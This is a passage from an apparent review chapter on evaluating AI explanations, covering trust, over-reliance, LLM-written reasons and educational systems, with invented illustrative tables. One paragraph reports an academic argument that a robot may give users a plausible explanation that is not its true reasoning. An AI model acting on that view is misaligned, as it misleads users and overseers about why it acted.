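| Measure | Printed formula | Bar chart | Written account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the model | **4** | 7 | 7 |
| Fidelity on the eight records | **8 of 8** | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Teachers' accuracy in predicting flags (invented) | **98%** | 76% | 64% |
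| Teachers' accuracy on next term's students (invented) | 74% | **80%** | 68% |
| Felt understanding, from 1 to 5 (invented) | 3.4 | 3.8 | **4.6** |

The printed formula scores highest on fidelity because it is the model, and on predicting flags because teachers can do the sum. The chart could still score highest on new students if its model were more accurate about them. Teachers might also learn about the bonus by comparing charts, because the bar for three missed assignments is 6 points long for a student who has failed one quiz but 8 points long for Ana, which suggests that the two problems are worse together. The written account gets the highest ratings because it reads like a note from a colleague, although it omits the missed assignments.

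Even the row for size depends on what we count. If we measured the size of the explanations instead of the models, the written account would rank first because it has only two reasons, while the chart has three bars and the formula has four numbers.

### When simplified tasks and ratings mislead

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, found this kind of disagreement in experiments. They showed people photographs of 24 plates of food and a simulated AI's judgement of whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the plates. It explained half of its answers by showing four plates it classed as similar, and the other half by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

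In one experiment, 183 people did a simplified task in which they saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people judged the plates themselves. Of these, 65 had both the AI's advice and its explanations, and the rest had either no AI or advice without explanations.

In the simplified task, people predicted 64% of the AI's answers correctly whether it explained them by showing similar plates or by listing ingredients, and about 40% when the explanation was wrong. They preferred the AI that showed similar plates, by 62% to 38%. When people made their own decisions, the preference reversed, and 63% favoured the AI that listed ingredients. Their trust ratings reversed in the same way.

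When the AI's advice was wrong, people still gave the right answer 63% of the time if they saw similar plates, but only 48% if they saw ingredients. This difference had not appeared in the simplified task. Most people who made real decisions preferred the ingredient explanations, even though they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with them.

The researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same design and got the same main results, which strengthens the finding. But the "real" task was still a judgment about photographs, made by online workers with nothing at stake, so we can't tell from it how often simplified tasks would mislead a hospital or a college.

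Buçinca and colleagues attribute the difference to mental effort. People can't predict an AI's answer without studying its explanation, but they can judge a plate of food without reading one. In a smaller study that supports this idea, 11 people made the real decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as people had on the simplified task. Talking about the explanations probably made them pay more attention. A college that tries out a warning system in a staff meeting could make the same mistake, because teachers who discuss every chart there may barely glance at one when they have 30 flags to deal with before lunch.

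People's ratings of their own understanding were also a poor guide to performance. In the food experiment, explanations raised people's average agreement that they understood the AI's recommendation from 3.67 to 3.84 out of 5. One kind of explanation was much better than the other for catching errors, but the ratings did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.51). Buçinca and colleagues also describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which people who were more confident in their performance tended to perform worse. Experts, too, can be vastly overconfident about how well they understand explanation methods they helped to design, according to evidence cited in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025).

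People may prefer the explanation that shows what they expected to see. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a survey by Zofia Frackowiak in which 148 people looked at photographs of familiar animals and explanations of how a neural network had recognised them. Three methods had each highlighted parts of the image, and people chose up to two favourites without knowing which method had produced them. ProtoPNet received 1,045 points, ACE 763 and RISE 643.

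However, for some animals, people's choices were strongly linked to the features they had said were important for recognising them. ProtoPNet's score was linked to people naming stripes for tigers and zebras, and ACE's to people naming the trunk for elephants. The survey didn't test whether the network had used these features. ACE won for bison, and people with no experience of explanation methods preferred it. In a pilot, the methods' different graphics confused people, so Frackowiak redrew them all in one style. Otherwise, the survey would partly have compared drawing styles.

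Automated scores can mislead as well. Stefanowski cites experiments by Guidotti in which methods chosen for high fidelity often failed to recover all the features in the rules they were supposed to explain. This can happen when two features are correlated, as logins and missed assignments might be. An explanation based on logins could then match nearly every flag from a model that doesn't use them.

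### How often do researchers test explanations with people?

Most papers that introduce an explanation method do not test it with users. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 such papers from 12 leading computing conferences between 2014 and 2020. They found user studies in 22% of the papers, and studies involving experts in the relevant field in about 5%. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that look convincing. Automated tests became somewhat more common, but the share of papers with user studies stayed at around 20%.

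More recent counts of user studies are no higher. Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 papers from machine-learning conferences. In 11% of them, the researchers claimed to have run a user study, while in 56% they claimed to have tested faithfulness. For 2025, Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in about 19% of papers from a leading computer-vision conference and 20% from a language-processing one, but these samples were much smaller. The two reviews don't show that user studies have become rarer since 2020, because they covered different conferences and used different search terms. Neither covered conferences on human-computer interaction, where such studies are more common.

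Suh and colleagues give a far lower figure. They searched a database for papers on explainable AI and found 18,254. Only 253 of these had titles or abstracts with phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". They read those 253 papers and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested explanations with people.

The figure is almost certainly too low. The search terms left out "user study", the most common name for this kind of test, and the search would have missed any paper that described its participants only in the main text. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. That is fair for the wider literature, but for the leading conferences an estimate of 10% to 20% is better supported.

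Suh and colleagues read the 128 papers closely and found that 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many used students instead of the pilots or doctors the system was meant for. Some researchers simply asked people whether they thought the system was explainable, or compared their explanation with one that contained obvious errors.

In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who apply explainability methods, 44% had compared explanations with expert knowledge, 35% had used a numerical measure and 12% had run a user study. About 15% had not checked their explanations but assumed they were correct because they matched expectations. Asked about difficulties, 44% said they had not known how to check an explanation's quality.

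### Could there be a common standard?

Nauta and colleagues propose 12 desirable properties of explanations, which they call the Co-12. Six concern an explanation's content: it should be correct and complete, stay the same for identical inputs, change little for similar ones, help explain why something else did not happen, and use concepts that people understand. Three concern its presentation: its size, its format and whether it includes a measure of certainty. The last three are how relevant it is to the user's needs, how well it agrees with what the user already knows, and how far the user can control or correct it.

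The aim is a profile with a separate result for each property. Researchers have begun to use the list this way. For example, *EXCODER* (2026), which explains how models classify data recorded over time, draws its measures from the list. Researchers who can choose any test can choose one that their method passes, but a shared list makes omissions easier to see. In Nauta and colleagues' review, most papers that introduced a method and tested it numerically covered only one or two of the properties.

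But listing the properties doesn't resolve conflicts between them. A complete explanation, for example, is rarely short. Counterfactual explanations have the same problem. Stefanowski notes that people want them to be small, realistic and possible to act on. One fewer missed assignment is the smallest change that would remove Ana's flag, but if the deadlines have passed, her only remaining option is to write seven more forum posts.

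Stefanowski and colleagues deal with such conflicts by generating many counterfactuals and discarding any that another one matches or beats on every criterion. If too many remain, they use a formula to select the one closest to a hypothetical counterfactual with the best score on every criterion. Users don't have to state their preferences, which saves them time. But any formula for closeness gives each criterion a weight relative to the others, so users get a weighting they did not choose.

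The same objection applies to any single score. Suppose the college converts the teachers' ratings in the table above to a scale from 0 to 100 and averages them with the two accuracy figures. The formula gets 77, the chart 75 and the written account 74. If the ratings count double, the order reverses even though the systems are the same, and the account gets 78, the chart 74 and the formula 73. A tutor, an auditor and Ana could each have good reasons for different weights, and a reader couldn't tell from an overall score whose weights the college had used.

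Markus and colleagues argue that the reason for wanting an explanation should determine which of its properties matter most. They also found that some properties, including clarity, had no numerical measure. An explanation is clear, in their sense, if it gives a single rationale that is similar for similar cases. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) likewise argues that what researchers measure should depend on the context in which people will use the system.

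Moshkovitz and colleagues also reject a single universal benchmark. They want researchers to name a task and a group of users, measure how well those people perform, and check whether an automated score predicts the result. If fidelity predicted how many wrong flags teachers catch, a supplier could use it to compare new charts without running an experiment each time. The evidence would apply only to that task, so fidelity might be useless for predicting whether students improve. Their checklist for papers includes a precise definition, a claim that an experiment could disprove, a test of faithfulness, a concrete use and an evaluation with the intended users. Yet they list the design of "gold standard" benchmarks for the field as an open problem, so they have not ruled out common tests.

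A more modest standard might set only a minimum requirement, most obviously faithfulness. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider it necessary in most cases. But Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, argue that when a user asks a service robot about a surprising action, it may be better for the robot to give an explanation the user will understand and accept, even if it isn't the true one, as long as it fits the robot's behaviour. They require the real reasons when people need to correct faults, predict a critical system's behaviour or check that it complies with the law.

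One explanation often serves several purposes. The account of Ana's forum posts might start as a friendly prompt to a tutor and later be used as evidence in an appeal. Sheh and Monteath acknowledge that users may be unable to tell whether an explanation comes from the decision process or from a separate attempt to make sense of it. A minimum standard could require suppliers to state which kind they are providing.

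## Do explanations help people trust AI only when they should?

Ana's teacher may trust the warning system and still overrule one of its flags, or distrust it and accept every flag because the teacher has no time to check. Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will help in an uncertain situation. Reliance is behaviour, and an observer can record whether the teacher follows the system's advice. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and depends on how well it does its job.

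Researchers often draw conclusions about reliance from measurements of trust. Raees and Papangelis (2026), who reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, warn against this. People can give high ratings to a system that usually agrees with them, whether or not they can tell its good advice from its bad. Adding an explanation to a finished model also does not change how good its predictions are. If teachers trust the system more after seeing a bar chart, their trust may match its trustworthiness better or worse than before.

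### Counting two kinds of mistake

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Suppose teachers at Ana's college review the system's advice on 100 students without explanations, and then on 100 similar students with them. The system is right about 80 students each time. (The figures are invented.)

| | Right advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
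|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without explanations** | 72 | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| **With explanations** | 78 | 2 | 17 | 3 |

Without explanations, the teachers accept 14 of the 20 pieces of wrong advice, so over-reliance is 70%. They reject 8 of the 80 pieces of right advice, so under-reliance is 10%. With explanations, over-reliance rises to 85% and under-reliance falls to 2.5%.

The teachers decide correctly when they accept right advice or reject wrong advice. They make 78 correct decisions without explanations and 81 with them. So a supplier could truthfully report that explanations improved the teachers' decisions, even though the explanations also made them worse at catching the system's mistakes.

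These rates don't show whether the advice changed anyone's mind, because a teacher who accepts a wrong flag may have already made the same mistake. Researchers can find out by asking for a judgement before they show the advice. Suppose the teachers' initial judgements were correct in 11 of the 20 cases where the advice was wrong. If they kept their answer in 6 of those 11 cases, their *relative self-reliance* is 6/11, or 55%. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which people switch to the advice when they were wrong at first and the advice is right. Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed took this approach.

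### What can an explanation add to a good record?

Lipton asks why anyone would need interpretability to trust a model. If trust is just confidence that a model will perform well, people can trust a sufficiently accurate model without interpreting it. By that definition, a college that knew its system was correct for 80% of students would not need explanations to trust it.

Lipton suggests several other things that trust could mean. Some people may feel more at ease with a model they understand, even if understanding it serves no other purpose. Others may doubt that the test measured what they care about. We might trust a model to forecast crime accurately but not to account for racial bias in police records, or for its own effect in sending more officers to the same neighbourhoods. People who hand over control may also care about which cases the model gets right. They lose little by handing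 over if it makes mistakes only where people do too, but they have a reason to keep supervising it if it fails on cases that people find easy.

This last concern matters most for reliance. Ana's teacher knows from the 80% figure that about one student in five will get wrong advice, but not whether Ana is one of them. A teacher who knows nothing else can do no better than accept all the advice. To beat 80%, the teacher needs information that helps distinguish right advice from wrong. That information could come from knowing Ana or from an explanation, but an explanation helps only if explanations tend to look worse when the system is wrong.

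### Apartments, reviews and mazes

Before chatbots became common, researchers tested explanations mostly on small, specialised models. In the experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 participants to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The models used either two features or eight but gave essentially the same predictions, and only some participants could see the weights.

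People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at working out what it would predict, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely. People who could see a model's weights were also less able to notice and correct its large mistakes than people who saw only its output. The researchers suspected information overload. A teacher who is busy checking that 9 + 4 − 1 makes 12 might similarly fail to notice that the number of missed assignments is wrong.

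*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, tested whether a person and an AI could do better together than either could alone. In earlier studies that found a benefit from explanations, the AI was more accurate than the people, so anything that made them agree with it would have raised their scores. Bansal's team therefore used an AI about as accurate as the participants, who judged whether reviews were positive and answered questions from a law-school admission test. Working with the AI improved their results, but explanations brought no further improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong.

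Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues thought people might have good reasons for ignoring explanations. If checking an AI's answer takes as long as doing the task, checking saves no time, so people will either do the task themselves or accept the answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) reports five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use, and how much people could earn for a correct answer. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was difficult but the explanation was easy to check. For example, someone who sees the AI's route drawn on a maze can spot where it crosses a wall without solving the maze.

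Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld concluded more broadly, as *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) summarises, that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer. Most explanations of predictions about the future don't allow this. Ana's teacher can't verify that she will fail from a chart that gives 8 points to her missed assignments, though a list of those assignments would at least let the teacher check the record.

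### Written explanations make most answers more convincing

Language models usually give reasons for their answers without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how these reasons affect people's reliance on the answers in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight yes-or-no factual questions, each with a language model's answer. Half of the answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. The explanations gave reasons for believing the answer but did not describe how the model had reached it.

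| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed more often with wrong answers because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, so they helped people tell the two apart.

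The best choice still depends on how accurate the model is. When half its answers were wrong, people did best with sources alone, deciding correctly 52.6% of the time, compared with 51.5% when they also had explanations. If the model had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have decided correctly 74.2% of the time with both and 69.2% with sources alone. By this calculation, adding explanations to sources raises overall accuracy once the model is right more than about 57% of the time, even though people catch fewer of its mistakes when they have explanations. A college that cares mainly about rare but serious errors could reasonably choose sources alone.

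People agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. One answer stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, figures that imply a share of about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions like this. People agreed with 69.7% of those answers, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so something else about those questions may account for part of the difference.

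Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared kinds of written explanation. They recruited 125 high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which were too hard for most of them to solve. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either the model's full written reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer.

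| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments increase "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. False trust was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation, and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other groups. People with the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and about as many wrong ones. Over-reliance was higher only among people who saw the one-sided argument, by about 4 percentage points. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily explain either that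 increase or the 7-point drop among people who saw both sides. Two-sided arguments are promising, but a larger study would have to confirm the benefit.

The participants' own ratings were a poor guide to whether an explanation helped. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written the argument afterwards. They said the same of the full reasoning in 56.5% of cases. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, though only half of the answers in the study were right.

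### When people can look at the evidence

Sources help only if people read them, and 189 of Kim and colleagues' 308 participants never clicked on one. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, made reading easier by putting the evidence in the same window as the AI's answer. They gave 208 people eight claims of the kind fact-checkers investigate, such as one about whether a windmill ever generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, people saw the AI's verdict, its percentage certainty and two documents they could open. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. Instead of an explanation, a control group read a sentence restating the verdict and certainty. Everyone then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

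People used 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones. The kind of explanation made no significant difference to how often they used the verdicts, but people who got explanations read less. In the control group, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. Because assignment to the groups was random, the explanations probably caused the drop.

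People who reported more trust in the AI used its explanations more (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less (−0.29). Both links are weak, with trust accounting for less than a tenth of the variation in either. They also don't show whether the trust or the behavior came first. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", but others may have lost trust because they checked and found a mistake. The study also can't show how much the evidence reduced over-reliance, since every participant had access to it.

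A language model can also point to evidence in the question itself. Gor, Sung and colleagues studied this in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), using two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. Each team gave its own answer, saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. Teams were right 42.8% of the time at first and 81.7% after seeing the AI answers. Someone who always picked the better of the two AI answers would have been right 77.6% of the time.

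Teams rarely misjudged when to rely on the AI in this setting. The researchers found that teams switched from a correct answer to a wrong one from the AI in 1.7% of cases, and failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9%. The second figure rose to 64.5% when one of the AI systems agreed with the team's own mistake.

Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues in the question. In one match, a team switched to the answer from the less confident of its two AI teammates because a player trusted its citation more, and that answer was correct. But players were often drawn to superficial features. Quotations and wording similar to the question predicted which explanation players would choose, while coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question predicted which answer was right. Grounding in evidence was the only feature examined that was among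 the best predictors of both players' choices and correct answers.

Nobody assigned these explanations at random, so the systems that cited clues may simply have been better. Teams also relied on an explanation in only 4.4% of the cases where they revised an answer, compared with 54.8% for agreement between the AI systems and 35.0% for their own knowledge.

### Giving explanations when trust is too high or too low

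If trust affects how people treat the next piece of advice, the same explanation might help at one moment and do harm at another. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked doctors to diagnose patients from written symptoms and laypeople to answer science questions. Everyone worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI, learned the correct answer after each one, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

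When doctors' own diagnosis differed from the AI's, their last trust rating was a good predictor of whether they would accept the AI's diagnosis. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

The researchers then gave some people an argument for the AI's answer only when their trust was at 4 or below. In these low-trust moments, under-reliance fell by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and the AI. Other people saw reasons the AI might be wrong, but only when their trust was above 8, and over-reliance fell by 10% to 23%. Showing the same material every time worked less well, and doctors became less accurate when they always saw supporting arguments. A forced ten-second pause also reduced over-reliance among highly trusting people in the science task,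 although it gave them no new information.

These results suggest that timing matters, but each condition had only 20 or 30 people. The method also depends on asking people to rate their trust after every decision, and few teachers would do that for each of 30 flags. The researchers tried to infer trust from behaviour instead, but could not do it accurately enough.

Trust can also help and harm decisions at the same time. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested explanations that people could explore through a chat. People with more trust were better at adopting the AI's correct advice but worse at keeping their own correct answers. These effects offset each other, so trust did not correlate significantly with accuracy in cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

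### How the kinds of explanation compare

Results vary widely between experiments, so their average is a useful check. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles in which people sorted cases into categories. People who had AI advice with explanations outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, enough to move an average performer to about the 70th percentile. Most of that benefit came from the advice. People who had explanations outperformed those who had the same kind of advice without them by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average performer to about the 54th percentile.

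Even this small gain may be an overestimate. In studies with a low risk of bias, it was 0.05 and not statistically significant, while in those with a high risk it was 0.28. The effect also varies between tasks, so an explanation may still help a good deal in a particular setting. The average measures accuracy, not over-reliance, and as with the teachers, one can improve while the other gets worse.

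Haag compared three types of explanation. Feature attributions improved performance by 0.11 standard deviations over advice alone and similar examples by 0.07, while counterfactuals made it worse by 0.02. Only the effect of attributions was statistically significant, and the three types did not differ significantly from one another. Haag did not treat readable models as a separate type and did not include written accounts or evidence that people can check, so for those we have to turn to single experiments.

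| Kind of explanation | Compared with | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Readable model | A model with hidden weights | People predicted the simple model better but corrected fewer large mistakes (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues) |
| Feature attribution | Advice alone | Decisions improved slightly on average (Haag) |
| Written account | An answer alone | People agreed more with right and wrong answers (Kim and colleagues) |
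| Sources | An answer alone | People agreed more with right answers and less with wrong ones (Kim and colleagues) |

Evidence that people can check has the best result in this table, but we can't rank all four kinds of explanation from it because the experiments used different tasks. People priced apartments in one and answered trivia questions in another, and a source can settle a factual question but not whether Ana will fail. Only Kim and colleagues' experiment directly compares two of the four kinds, written accounts and sources, on the same questions. But its sources were real and mostly accurate, and the researchers did not test bad ones.

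To compare types of explanation directly, researchers would give similar groups of people the same decisions and the same advice, but show each group a different explanation, either a printed formula, a bar chart, a written account or the underlying records. They would also need participants who know the work. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, who may miss mistakes that an experienced teacher would catch without any explanation.

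## Which explanations help students and teachers?

The experiments on trust counted how often people followed good advice and rejected bad advice. Unlike a bank explaining why it refused a loan, a college wants to teach, so it can also judge an explanation by how much students know afterwards. The explanation can be part of the teaching, because a student who reads why a program suggested an exercise may learn something about how to study.

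### What educational systems do

*Trustworthy Intelligent Education* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts educational AI by task: estimating what learners can do, recommending material, analysing how people learn, working with content such as exam questions, and assisting teachers. Four familiar products cover most of these tasks.

| System | What it produces | What a student could do with an explanation | What a teacher could do with an explanation |
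|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring system | The next task, or a hint | Change a poor study habit | Check that the task fits the lesson |
| Dashboard | An estimate of each skill | Choose what to practise, or dispute the estimate | Decide which topic to teach again |
| Risk prediction | A flag such as Ana's | Correct a wrong record, or ask for help | Choose what kind of help to offer |
| Marking aid | A mark and comments | Improve the next piece of work | Correct a wrong mark before the student sees it |

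An explanation can also get in the way of learning. If a marking aid explains every mistake by writing out the right answer, the student has nothing left to work out. Reading about a tutor's statistics also takes time away from practice.

### How a tutor estimates what a student knows

Nobody can observe knowledge directly, so a tutoring system infers it from a student's answers. Yu and colleagues distinguish cognitive diagnosis, which estimates a student's skills on the assumption that they stay fairly stable, from knowledge tracing, which follows those skills as the student learns and forgets.

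One simple method, performance factors analysis, counts a student's earlier right and wrong answers on a skill. It turns a weighted sum of these counts into the probability that the next answer will be right. With invented weights, the calculation for percentages might be:

total = −0.5 + 0.4 × right answers − 0.1 × wrong answers

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

The −0.5 reflects how hard the skill is, and *e* is about 2.718. Ana has answered three questions correctly and two wrongly. Her total is −0.5 + 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.5, which gives a probability of 62%.

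An open learner model shows Ana this estimate. She might object that one of her wrong answers was a typing mistake. If her teacher agrees and corrects the record to four right and one wrong, her total rises to 1.0 and the estimate to 73%. Ana can raise this objection only if she can see the answers behind the estimate. A display with one bar for each skill is comprehensible in Doran and colleagues' sense. It becomes interpretable if it also shows the formula and her answers, and she can follow them.

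The designer also has to decide how much control to give Ana. She could change the figure herself, or answer a few more questions to show that it is wrong. *Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2019) mentions anecdotal evidence that students trusted a tutor more when they could not change its assessment of them. This may be because an estimate that anyone can edit tells them little.

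Some evidence suggests that open learner models help people learn. Conati and colleagues cite Long and Aleven, who found a positive effect in an algebra tutor designed to improve students' ability to assess themselves. They also cite a preliminary study of a program that coaches people for job interviews, in which seeing the model seemed to improve users' interview skills and their view of their own abilities. According to *How Learner Control and Explainable Learning Analytics on Skill Mastery* (2024), Barria-Pineda and colleagues found that explanations made students engage more with the material a system recommended, and that their success rates rose.

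### An experiment on explaining hints

Conati and colleagues tested explanations in a program that teaches university students an algorithm for solving constraint satisfaction problems. In these problems, several choices have to fit together, as in a timetable. Students work through them by pressing buttons that carry out or undo steps of the algorithm. The program gives a hint when a student's behaviour resembles that of earlier students who learned little.

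To build the program that gives students hints, researchers grouped 110 earlier users by their behaviour and how much they learned, then extracted 19 rules that distinguished the groups. One rule links frequent use of the Reset button to lower learning. For each new student, the program adds up the weights of the rules that match the student's actions and divides by the total weight for that group. In one example, the lower-learning rules that a student matches have a combined weight of 432 out of 1,383, which gives a score of 0.31. The student matches no higher-learning rules, so the program predicts low learning and recommends using Reset less. This method put 84% of users in the correct group. In an earlier study, students learned more with the hints than without them.

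The researchers then added six pages of explanation that students could open from a hint. Three gave reasons, such as why the program had predicted low learning, and three showed how it had calculated its scores and rankings. The researchers left out the details of how the program had grouped earlier users, to avoid overwhelming students.

For the experiment, 72 students read a textbook chapter, took a test, solved three problems with the program and took a second test. The program gave no hints to 25 of them because it judged that they didn't need any. Of the rest, 30 could open explanations and 17 could not. The researchers measured learning as a share of the improvement that was possible:

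learning gain = (second score − first score) / (maximum score − first score)

A student who went from 40 to 70 out of 100 would have a gain of 0.5, having gained 30 of the 60 points still available. The 24 students who opened at least one explanation averaged a gain of 0.49, and the 17 without explanations averaged 0.45. Chance could easily account for this difference (p = 0.7).

Reading the explanations led students to find the hints more helpful, trust the program more to give appropriate ones, and be more willing to use hints again. However, they did not report a significantly better understanding of why they had received the hints. Their extra trust is hard to justify on this evidence, since neither their learning nor their reported understanding measurably improved.

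Even the effect on trust is uncertain, because the researchers excluded the six students who could have opened an explanation but never did. Some of them said the hint was already clear enough, and others had not wanted a hint at all. The control group probably included similar students, but the researchers had no way to identify and exclude them. The students who read explanations may therefore have been more interested in the hints from the start than the control group was.

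### Which students benefited?

Conati and colleagues also measured 11 abilities and personality traits. Less conscientious students tended to learn more with explanations than without them, while more conscientious students tended to learn less (p = 0.035). The researchers suggest that conscientious students follow hints even without an explanation, whereas others need a reason to follow them.

This is plausible, but they tested each of the 11 characteristics separately. Even if none of them mattered, the chance of at least one p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold would be about 43% (1 − 0.95¹¹, if the tests are independent). The finding is better treated as a hypothesis to test in another experiment.

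Students who enjoy mental effort spent more time on the explanations. Strong readers found the hints less confusing when they had explanations, but weaker readers found them more confusing, probably because the pages contained so much text. A college that gave every student the same long explanation might therefore help strong readers but confuse weaker ones.

Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) followed up on these results in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*. They recruited students who scored low on both conscientiousness and enjoyment of mental effort, because the first study suggested that such students would benefit from explanations but tend to ignore them. For 20 students, the first page of the explanation opened automatically beside each hint. Another 16 had to click a button to see it, and only seven of them ever did.

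Students who were automatically shown the page spent an average of 34 seconds per hint looking at explanations, compared with 7 seconds in the other group. Their average learning gain was 0.7, compared with 0.2. They also reported a better general understanding of why they received hints.

This is the best evidence here that explaining a tutor's hints can improve learning, but the effect is suspiciously large. The gap between the groups was almost three standard deviations, and it came from a small change to one window in a session of at most two and a half hours. In the group that had to click, the two students who spent by far the longest on the later pages learned very little. Both groups could read explanations, so the experiment compared ways of delivering them and cannot show how students would have done with hints alone. A larger study with a third group that got hints but no explanations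 would resolve much of this uncertainty.

Few studies test what students learn. The reviews described earlier found that most papers introducing an explanation method don't test it with people. Studies in education often measure something other than learning. For example, Ooge and colleagues found that visual explanations could raise high-school students' initial trust in a system that recommends exercises. Bahel and colleagues knew of only two earlier projects that had designed and tested explanations tailored to individual users, one for a music recommender and one for a tutor. *How Learner Control and Explainable Learning Analytics on Skill Mastery* reports that research on explainable AI with middle-school students is rare.

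### Explanations in a teacher's own terms

Teachers can compare an explanation with what they already know about their subject and their students. In *The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers’ Trust and Acceptance* (2025), Feldman-Maggor, Cukurova and colleagues asked 41 practising chemistry teachers about recommendations from educational AI that came with different kinds of explanation. The teachers understood explanations based on knowledge of the subject better than those based on patterns in data.

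If Ana were taking chemistry, a subject explanation might be that she forgets to balance equations before calculating quantities. A data-driven explanation might be that students with similar answers usually got the next question wrong. The subject explanation gives her teacher an idea of what to teach her, and the teacher can check it by looking at her work.

The study also found positive correlations between teachers' understanding of the recommendations, their trust in them and their acceptance of them. Feldman-Maggor and colleagues interpret this as support for a model in which explanations increase trust by making a system easier to understand. The correlations fit that model, but they would also appear if teachers who already liked the technology gave high ratings to everything.

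These correlations also can't show that the trust was justified. Suppose one teacher reports high trust and accepts nine of ten recommendations, while another reports low trust and accepts four. Trust and acceptance rise together whether all ten recommendations are right or only five are, but in the second case the trusting teacher has accepted at least four wrong ones.

The teachers' views about teaching and the amount of work they might save also influenced whether they would adopt such systems. The potential to save work is a reason for caution, because a teacher who accepts recommendations to save time has little reason to check them.

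An explanation in familiar terms may also persuade teachers simply because it is familiar. The educators Swamy and colleagues interviewed often disagreed about what separates passing students from failing ones. For one kind of course, they mentioned the total time students spent on videos six times as a sign of passing and six times as a sign of failing. An explanation that cited video time would have confirmed some educators' beliefs and contradicted others', regardless of what the model had done.

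People may also judge the same reasoning differently depending on who offers it. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* describes a study in which participants saw pairs of explanations for the same student, attributed either to two models or to two human teaching assistants. They trusted the models less the more the explanations differed, but their trust in the teaching assistants stayed about the same. Participants sometimes used a model's reasons to plan help for a student even when they did not trust it much, so a survey of their trust would not have predicted what they did.

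Teachers can also be sensibly sceptical. *How Learner Control and Explainable Learning Analytics on Skill Mastery* cites a study by Szymanski and colleagues of a system that writes distractors, the incorrect options in multiple-choice questions. When the system performed poorly, teachers preferred to rely on their own expertise rather than its explanations.

### Helping trainee teachers assess students

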